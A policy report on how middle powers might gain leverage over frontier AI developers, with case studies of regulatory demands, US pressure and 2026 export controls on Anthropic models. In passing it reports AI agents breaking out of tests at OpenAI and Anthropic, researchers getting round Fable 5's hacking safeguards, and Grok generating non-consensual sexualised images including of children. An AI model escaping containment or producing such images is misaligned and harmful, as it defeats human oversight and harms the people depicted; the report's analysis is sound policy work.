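Some countries might gain influence by being useful to both the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran starts from the premise that even someone with a large AI model's full set of weights may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, much as drug regulators approved medicines based on clinical trials without fully understanding how the medicines worked. This gives authority to those who run the procedures and have a reputation for running them honestly.

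The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's models, and neither is likely to accept the other's certificates. According to Tran, a capable country with ties to both can use this by delaying its commitments to keep its options open, siding with one power on some matters but not others, or translating between the two sets of rules and helping them converge. For example, Singapore might design a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, run it on American and Chinese models under the same conditions, and issue a certificate that both governments recognise.

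Brokering is the way to gain bargaining power that is most closely connected to what companies do, because the broker checks their models. It also requires no threats. But it works only while both sides want the broker's services, and either can withdraw. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that how neutral a country can be depends on what each power thinks winning would mean. If the US government expects advanced AI to decide a war, it will keep its best models from third countries as well as from China, and Singapore will have no models to certify.

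Kazakhstan is testing whether a country can still work with both the American and Chinese AI blocs. In June 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica, and three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has minerals and cheap electricity that both sides want, and a data-centre deal involving Nvidia that could be worth up to $10 billion. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) quotes Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, who says "everyone is hedging" but her country is in a very precarious position. So far the two memberships have brought Kazakhstan investment but have not visibly changed how any developer behaves.

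### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of this leverage depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
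| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy. The leading developers have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States still controls the supply of chips. US security agencies restrict access to the best models, perhaps with exceptions for allied governments. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of such a system in the American restrictions of June 2026. A chokepoint is most valuable in this world because a country that has one can harm the United States in return if Washington cuts off its access. Norms would need to bind only a handful of developers to address nearly all the danger. But the US government would make many of the decisions about their models, so a middle power would need leverage over Washington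 more than over the companies.

With slower progress and the same large gap, countries would have more time to build bargaining power and negotiate over who gets which models. Import contracts with terms on testing and security would probably be most useful in this scenario, because customers would still badly need the best models, but a developer could spend a few weeks on tests without falling far behind.

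If the gap between the leading models and their alternatives is small, a government can give up any one company's model without losing much, so its threats to block a product become more believable. But those threats also achieve less, at least against the gravest risks, because models with nearly the same dangerous abilities may already be free to download. Fast progress makes this worse, since each new ability spreads before anyone has prepared for it. If progress is slow, ordinary product rules and government purchasing may be enough, and a country would have little reason to spend billions on a chokepoint.

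Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that chokepoints are valuable to a country's economic and political position in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Their value for influencing developers' conduct depends more heavily on the gap between the strongest models and the alternatives staying large. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Washington briefly cut off foreign access to the strongest models, but Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier were available at very low prices.

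### The case for adopting AI well instead

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers should worry less about who builds the models. They think the race to build frontier models is over for everyone except the two leaders, but the race to use them well is still open. A country that reorganises its hospitals, courts and factories around AI could do better than one that spends ten years on a national model, and they warn against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives".

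This view overlaps with the search for leverage. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation lists four problems that a middle power has to solve: how to guarantee access to imported AI, which economic bottleneck to occupy, how to reform the public sector, and how to support citizens as income shifts from wages to capital and to the countries that build AI. The first two involve leverage. The approaches differ mainly in their priorities. Leicht and Ball would put most of a government's money and attention into adoption, and use leverage to maintain the supply of imported AI.

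The more successfully a country adopts AI, the more it loses if a developer withdraws, which makes it harder to hold that developer to norms. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around Claude will advise ministers not to upset Anthropic. But a country that uses AI widely and well is also a more valuable customer, and it learns things that a regulator in a country with little AI would miss. Its hospitals find out which errors a model makes, and its banks see new kinds of fraud early. A government could collect reports from them and use these to demand specific repairs, which are harder for a company to dismiss than general worries. This works for product norms but not for development norms, because customers cannot observe how a model is developed.

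A country can best combine adoption with leverage if it keeps the ability to switch suppliers. Software that works with several models may not get the most out of any of them, but a government that wants to influence the companies should probably accept that drawback in its most essential services.

### Pax Silica and the price of membership

Middle powers would have more leverage if they combined their chokepoints, but many of the countries that hold them have already joined an American-led group, Pax Silica. It covers the AI supply chain from minerals to models, and by late June 2026 it had 24 members, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU. Its purpose is to make supply chains more secure against pressure from China. A member that withheld equipment or memory to pressure an American developer would be creating the kind of supply risk the group exists to prevent.

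*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it would undermine the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. The *Global Times* has an obvious interest in European doubts about Washington, but Brookings also reports that France at first opposed membership. The EU joined anyway, and the European Commission stressed that the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding, so the members legally keep control of their exports.

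Washington has since asked for more. In October 2026 the State Department said publicly that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence". That came close to the position in the draft letter leaked in August. In November the United States tried to turn the group into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries signed the resulting declaration in San Francisco, far fewer than the 24 that had joined the group by June.

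The European objection bears directly on the case for leverage. A government that accepts limits on its own AI rules in exchange for a secure supply has used its bargaining power, but it is then less free to make demands of the companies. The dispute also shows that European governments can resist when they agree with one another, though they had not agreed in June.

A government that offers land and electricity in return for influence also needs its citizens to accept the deal, and they may object. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

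### Why coalitions come apart

A private offer can tempt any member of a coalition. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and got access to advanced models. Chatham House calls the country a valued partner and "not a vassal state". The deal may well have been the Emirates' best choice, but it removed a rich potential member from any group of middle powers that might have bargained for common terms.

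A coalition can fail even when its members trust each other fairly well. Suppose five countries hold out for common terms worth $100 million a year to each of them, while each also has a private offer worth $60 million. If the coalition fails, those who waited get nothing, so holding out makes sense for a country only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60%. Suppose it believes that each of the other four is 85% likely to stay. If success requires all four, and they decide independently, the chance is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. The country takes the private offer, and so do the others if they reason in the same way.

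If the coalition can succeed with any four of its five members, its chance of success rises to about 89% and holding out becomes the better choice. That estimate is optimistic because one departure often encourages the next. Still, a coalition that can succeed without one of its members is much safer than one that needs them all. A group with one essential member, such as the Netherlands in lithography, is more vulnerable because Washington would know to approach that member first.

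Brookings proposes rules that would give members more to lose by leaving. They would get access to shared computers and models in proportion to their contributions, and would lose it if they stopped contributing. Members could still make deals with American or Chinese companies, but could not hand over shared assets or weaken the group's security. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single government could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

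The EU's purchase of COVID-19 vaccines may be a closer precedent for common import terms. In 2020 its members let the Commission negotiate for all of them and agreed not to bargain separately with the same manufacturers. Germany still arranged to get 30 million extra doses from BioNTech, a German company. The other governments complained, but they stayed in the scheme, which went on to supply the whole bloc. But they had one big advantage over a coalition on AI, because the manufacturers' home governments were not offering individual members a better deal if they left.

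## Do companies comply or leave when a smaller market sets terms?

Most American technology companies that have faced demands from smaller markets since 2023 have stayed and changed something, though usually something cheap. There have been enough of these demands to compare the companies' responses with the prediction that a developer weighing only costs and sales would leave any country whose rules cost more to follow than the market is worth.

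### Italy and ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked users in Italy almost at once and refunded subscribers there. On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

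Some of OpenAI's changes applied only in Italy, where new users had to give a date of birth. People throughout Europe got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Three days before the service returned, OpenAI also gave users everywhere a switch that kept their conversations out of training. It did not credit the Garante for the switch, and other regulators had been asking similar questions. OpenAI did not retrain its models without Italians' data, which would have been expensive, and the Garante did not insist that it do so.

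Italian revenue can hardly explain why OpenAI came back. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI challenged the fine in court and objected that it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. But a notice, a form and an age screen cost little to add, and by mid-April 2023 the other European data-protection authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had given up on Italy, it might soon have had to give up on Germany and France as well.

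The Garante could move so quickly partly because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, which left each national authority free to act alone. In February 2024 OpenAI's Dublin company took over responsibility for European users' data, and the Irish regulator became the lead authority. The Garante can still act alone against a company with no EU establishment, as it did against China's DeepSeek in 2025, but repeating its 2023 order against OpenAI would be harder.

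### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests on his social network, X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the people in them were children. On 9 January 2026 X limited image creation on the network to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so the day after. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January.

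X gave way on 14 January and announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It also promised to stop Grok from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February, on the condition that X keep its written promises.

Two countries that contribute very little to X's income had therefore seen a worldwide change within four days of the first block, but they were only partly responsible for it. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of the announcement, and California has far more power over xAI than Malaysia does. Britain had threatened large fines, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. The change was also incomplete. In the following weeks, Reuters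 reporters testing Grok could still get sexualised images of people, even after telling it that the people had not consented.

The EU was slower but went further. Later in January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok under its law on online platforms. In the summer, the EU amended the AI Act, and since 2 December AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material have been illegal in the EU, Help Net Security reports. The ban applies even if X abandons its earlier promise.

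### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at the secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ten days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Staff had discussed warning the police but decided against it because they saw no credible plan for an imminent attack.

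Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa on 24 February. He said afterwards that they had brought no substantial new measures and that the government was keeping all its options open. On 26 February OpenAI wrote to him, promising to refer users to the police on weaker evidence than before, set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and get better at spotting banned users who return, as the attacker had done with a second account. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

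Solomon had no law to threaten OpenAI with. A bill on online harms had died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended, and Canadian law did not require a chatbot company to report a user like this one. OpenAI probably acted mainly because of the publicity, along with the prospect of a new law and lawsuits. The contact with the police is specific to Canada, while the new criteria for referrals appear to apply more widely.

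The promises also required little change from OpenAI, which already monitored conversations and referred some users to the police. It only had to lower its threshold for referrals. Canada has no obvious way to check whether it did, because the police see only the cases OpenAI refers. A lower threshold is also not clearly better, because the police will receive more reports about people who were writing a novel or were briefly upset, and some users in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them.

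### Products that reached Europe late

AI companies often keep a product out of Europe for a while without any order from a regulator.

- Google opened Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. The Irish regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information. Bard arrived in July with extra privacy controls, and Google agreed to report back after three months.
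- Anthropic opened its Claude website to people in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and to people in the EU ten months later.
- Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. It blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open their products to competitors.
- Meta's AI assistant took 18 months to get from the United States to the EU, where it launched in March 2025 with text only. In between, the Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta began that training in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

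In all four cases the company ended up offering its product in Europe, and any concessions it made were generally for Europeans alone. A delay can help a regulator, as it did the Irish one with Bard, because a company waiting to launch has a reason to answer questions quickly. But Europeans go without the product in the meantime. They waited ten months for the Claude website, and Anthropic released a new generation of Claude during that time.

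Regulation does not explain all of these delays. Canada had no AI law, yet it got Bard seven months after the EU did and Claude about three weeks after. For much of that time, Google was in a dispute with Ottawa over payments for news. But companies also have to support local languages, set up payments and customer support, and secure enough computing capacity, and they may launch later in a market of 41 million people for those reasons. They also have some interest in blaming a law for a delay they would have needed anyway.

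Since September 2024, Meta's licences have barred companies based in the EU from using the open-weight Llama models that can interpret images, although Europeans may use products that others build with them. Meta said it did this because European regulation was unpredictable. The restriction costs Meta little because it gives the models away, so it loses no sales.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

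The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025 and released a list of signatories three weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and IBM signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, although Google complained that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers are signatories.

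xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It argued that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign at all, on the grounds that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. But Meta did not leave. It still offers its assistant to Europeans.

xAI's choice is interesting because the chapter it accepted covers catastrophic risks, where a foreign government might expect the most resistance. One explanation is cost. xAI had already published a draft safety framework of its own, so the safety chapter mostly asked it to do more carefully, and report to Brussels, what it already claimed to do. The copyright chapter affects which data a company can train on, and a company cannot easily change that for Europe alone.

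A company that signs has only promised to comply. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other campaigners pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

### The AI Office's first formal requests

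The AI Office began asking companies for evidence on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. EU competition law uses the same term for the milder of two ways in which the Commission can ask a company for information. Under the AI rules, too, a company that does not answer risks a fine for its silence only if the Commission sends another request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

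More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, MLex reports. Many of the letters dealt with copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or that had ignored its informal questions on copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know

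- how they prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission did not send requests to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. It did not name the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

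The Commission's tone hardened within a few weeks, after AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for the developers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

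OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In October it sent both companies further questions, this time about the incidents in their laboratories. The independent experts who advise the Office helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Both companies replied, but their answers are not public, so outsiders can say little about their quality.

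On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Fifteen weeks after the first letters, the Commission had not fined a developer under these rules or restricted a model.

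That is slow compared with the developers, who may release two or three new models in the same period, though not very slow for a regulator whose decisions have to survive in court. The AI Office employs more than 140 staff, but just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The open letter in November urged the Commission to follow up its requests by evaluating the models and, if necessary, to impose fines and take models off the market.

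OpenAI and Anthropic still answered a foreign regulator's formal questions about how they contain their models, and neither announced that it would leave Europe because of the requests. A small country could not count on getting the same response.

### Meta and Canadian news

Canada has the clearest case of a company that left part of a market and stayed out. The Online News Act, which Parliament passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to pay news publishers whose work appeared on them. In response, Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada on 1 August, months before the law took effect, and has not restored it.

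The payment was too small to explain on its own why Meta blocked news in Canada. Canadian officials estimated it at about C$62 million a year, or roughly 0.03% of Meta's worldwide revenue. But similar bills were before Congress and the California legislature, and paying in Canada would have strengthened the case for them. Meta also gave up very little by blocking news, while publishers lost a large part of their audience. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and outside estimates found that Canadians used Facebook about as much as before.

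Two weeks into the block, wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, and people there could not share news reports about the fires on Facebook. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Meta of putting profits ahead of safety. Meta replied that people could still reach official information on its services, blamed the law, and did not restore news.

Google, unlike Meta, chose to keep news in Canada under the same law. It had also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Officials had estimated its bill at C$172 million, so the threat won Google a large discount and a fixed limit on what it would owe. Removing news would have made Google's search engine worse, and people can switch to another in seconds, a problem Meta did not face.

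Australia had a different experience with Meta, at least for a time. Facebook removed news there in February 2021 and restored it about a week later, after the government softened its bill. Meta then signed agreements with publishers but announced in 2024 that it would not renew them, which suggests that a company may comply with a demand only until it is easier to refuse.

An AI developer could imitate Meta by withholding one feature, such as image generation or a voice mode, and selling everything else. Withholding the model itself would be much harder. Meta makes its money from advertising and could keep selling ads in Canada without the news, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their models. If either withheld its best model from Canada, its Canadian customers would have a good reason to pay a competitor.

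A company's response also depends on what the country demands. Meta would have had to pay publishers again in every country that copied the Canadian law, whereas a developer that has run a safety test can give the results to a second country at little extra cost. The Canadian case is therefore a poor guide to how developers would respond if a middle power asked for safety tests, and a much better guide to how they would respond if it asked them to pay a special tax or to pay for the books and newspapers in their training data.

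### What separates success from failure

| Demand | Population of the market | Company's response | Time | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: privacy and age checks for ChatGPT, 2023 | 59 million | OpenAI left, then returned with changes | 4 weeks | Italy and Europe, perhaps partly worldwide |
| EU: privacy and competition rules, 2023–25 | 450 million | Several companies launched products late | 2 to 18 months | Mostly Europe |
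| Canada: payments for news, 2023 | 41 million | Google paid | 5 months | Canada |
| | | Meta removed news | 6 weeks | Canada |
| EU: Code of Practice, 2025 | 450 million | Most signed, xAI in part; Meta refused | 3 weeks | Safety duties cover the whole model |
| Indonesia and Malaysia: an end to Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | 320 million | X restricted image editing | 4 days | Partly worldwide |
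| Canada: warnings to police, 2026 | 41 million | OpenAI promised new procedures | 2 days after the meeting | Canada, and apparently elsewhere |
| EU: formal requests for information, 2026 | 450 million | OpenAI and Anthropic answered follow-up questions | No penalty after 15 weeks | No known change |

The cost of the change explains more of these outcomes than market size does. Italy, Malaysia and Canada all got quick results when they asked for a form, a filter or a telephone number. The EU is many times larger than any of them but waited 18 months for Meta's assistant. Size probably matters more when a demand is expensive to meet. Only the EU has persuaded most of the leading American developers to sign a long document about how they test and secure their models, though the companies had already promised some of it in Seoul.

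The two responses to Canada's news law suggest that governments should also ask what a company would lose by leaving, which may have little to do with the country's population. A middle power whose banks and ministries pay for a developer's best model has more influence over that developer than a country of the same size whose citizens mostly use the free version.

Publicity helped against Grok and after Tumbler Ridge, but it failed against Meta during the wildfires. In the two AI cases, the public could see what the company had done wrong and roughly what it should do instead. Meta could tell Canadians that their government had caused the problem. A developer that withdraws a model because of a safety rule would probably blame the government too, so the government needs to explain the rule to its citizens before that happens.

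Pressure from several governments at once can make a company more or less willing to comply. It made compliance more attractive in the Grok case, because one technical change answered complaints from Indonesia, the United Kingdom and California. It made Meta more resistant to paying for news, because each government that copied Canada would have required a separate payment. Shared rules are therefore better suited to safety tests than to payments.

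These conclusions rest on a handful of cases that are known because they made the news. Since nearly all of them involved publicity, its effect is especially hard to judge. A regulator that got what it wanted with a polite letter would not appear in the table, and neither would a small country whose letter a developer ignored. The causes are also uncertain, because a company under pressure from its users, investors and home state at once rarely explains which of them persuaded it.

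Most of the cases also concern visible harms from products, such as a fake photograph, a child using a chatbot or a missing news story. Journalists could find these harms and test whether the company had fixed them. The cases are therefore weak evidence about norms for development, such as guarding model weights. No country of Canada's size has yet asked a frontier developer for anything that would delay a model by several months or cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cases cannot show whether it would comply or leave.

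## Do home governments support foreign rules, resist them or cut off access?

Both Meta and American trade officials objected to Canada's news law. Since 2025, the US government has pursued such complaints much more aggressively, using tariffs, sanctions and visa bans against governments that tax, fine or regulate American technology companies. It has rarely supported a foreign rule. In June 2026, it also ordered an American developer to stop serving foreigners for the first time.

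### Shielding the companies

In February 2025 President Donald Trump told his trade representative to consider tariffs on countries that tax the digital revenue of American companies, and promised to respond to foreign fines and regulations too. The usual legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on a country after an investigation finds its practices unfair. In August 2025 he threatened new tariffs and limits on buying American chips for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Governments that want to build data centres may fear the chip limits more than the tariffs.

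Canada withdrew its digital services tax on 29 June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and one day before the first payments were due. The tax would have taken 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, and the parliamentary budget officer expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

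India fared no better at first. It abolished its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, but by the end of August it faced American tariffs of 50%, partly because it bought Russian oil.

Britain has given way on some American demands and resisted others. It kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. In August 2025, after months of American objections, it dropped an order requiring Apple to give British authorities a way into encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. It reportedly issued a narrower order for British users soon afterwards. South Korea promised in a trade agreement that November that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies. By then its long-planned law on dominant platforms had stalled.

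The EU has kept its rules but has sometimes hesitated to enforce them. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion fine on Google for a few days because its trade commissioner worried about the American reaction. In December it fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Eleven days later the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face restrictions in return, among them SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital law, and four other Europeans who run organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

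The European Commission condemned the US travel bans but did not change the law. It opened its Grok investigation a month later and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. But an official who signs a fine now risks being barred from the United States, which matters personally to those who hope to visit a laboratory in San Francisco or have children at an American university.

Brazil's dispute began with the social network X. In August 2024 the company defied orders from a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, to block accounts he accused of spreading disinformation, and closed its Brazilian office. Moraes ordered internet providers to block the network. X came back after 39 days, once it had blocked the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines.

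In July 2025 Trump threatened a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He complained about Brazilian court orders to American social networks, although his main grievance was the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, the former president. The United States also opened a Section 301 investigation, cancelled the visa of Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes and imposed financial sanctions on him. Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted Bolsonaro and did not soften its position on platforms, and Brazil passed a new law on children's safety online while the tariffs were in force. Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff in November, and the US Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

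| Foreign measure | Share of the country's goods exports going to the US, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: digital services tax | About 76% | Dropped |
| India: tax on online advertising | About 20% | Dropped |
| Britain: order to Apple on encrypted backups | About 16% | Weakened |
| Britain: digital services tax | About 16% | Kept in the 2025 trade deal |
| South Korea: law on dominant platforms | About 19% | Stalled |
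| EU: platform and competition rules | About 21% | Kept |
| Brazil: court orders to social networks | About 12% | Kept |

Dependence on American customers explains fairly well how Canada and Brazil responded to American pressure, but it explains little about countries whose dependence falls between theirs. The EU and South Korea send similar shares of their exports to the United States, yet the EU conceded much less. The EU buys enough from American companies to be able to retaliate, and South Korea also has to consider the American troops stationed there.

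American tariff threats have become slower to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs, including those on Canada and Brazil, does not authorise tariffs. He can still impose them under Section 301, but that requires an investigation, which usually takes months and gives the other government time to bargain.

These disputes were about money, speech, competition and encryption, not how a developer tests or secures a frontier model, and several had domestic political causes. Home governments may therefore resist a rule on testing models for biological weapons risks less than these disputes suggest. The best evidence comes from the AI Act, which contains such rules.

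### Did American pressure delay the AI Act?

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by more than a year. The US government had wanted a weaker Act. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation, and that April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

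But Europeans had their own reasons to want a delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and several governments had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on high-risk rules in September. Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed a delay in November, a day before the Commission proposed one.

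The EU's choice of which rules to delay also suggests domestic causes. It postponed the high-risk rules, which burden thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, or the Commission's power to enforce them, although those rules fall mainly on a few American developers and were the ones the US mission had complained about. If Washington had dictated the changes, it would probably have chosen different rules to delay.

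American pressure may still have made it easier to agree on a delay, since it gave the Commission another reason to do what European companies wanted. It could matter more when the Commission decides on its first large fine for an AI developer. An official's quiet decision not to open an investigation leaves much less of a public record than a postponed law does.

### Overriding the companies: the Pentagon and Anthropic

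The US government protects American companies from foreign rules but expects them to obey its own demands, including demands to drop limits they have set for themselves. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of defence work. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. Anthropic sued, and the two sides were still in court in July, even though Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model against foreign targets.

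On 5 June a national security directive went further and required government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Middle powers usually worry that a developer will have too few norms, but in this case the home state punished a developer for keeping one. If a foreign ministry asked OpenAI to rule out some military use of its models, the company would have to risk its American government contracts to agree.

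### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Foreign diplomats were already complaining that the first participants were all American. Britain's AISI could soon test the model, but the EU could not.

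European officials had met Anthropic four or five times by May without getting access to Mythos, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was offering the EU its own new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if needed, IAPP reported. Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco. By 1 June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA said the two sides were still agreeing the conditions, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026).

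The next day Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The head of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed text also rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

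The order does not mention allied governments or their safety institutes. If AISI is another trusted partner, American officials see a model first and help decide whether AISI sees it before release. The White House followed the same sequence when it later interrupted AISI's access to new models.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with senior officials, who first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Anthropic resisted.

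On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

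Lawyers knew of no earlier case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model. The directive also took the unusual position that using a model remotely can count as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer who uses software remotely, without receiving its code, is not importing it. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. But the legal doubts did not restore anyone's access in the meantime, because Anthropic had chosen to comply and argue later.

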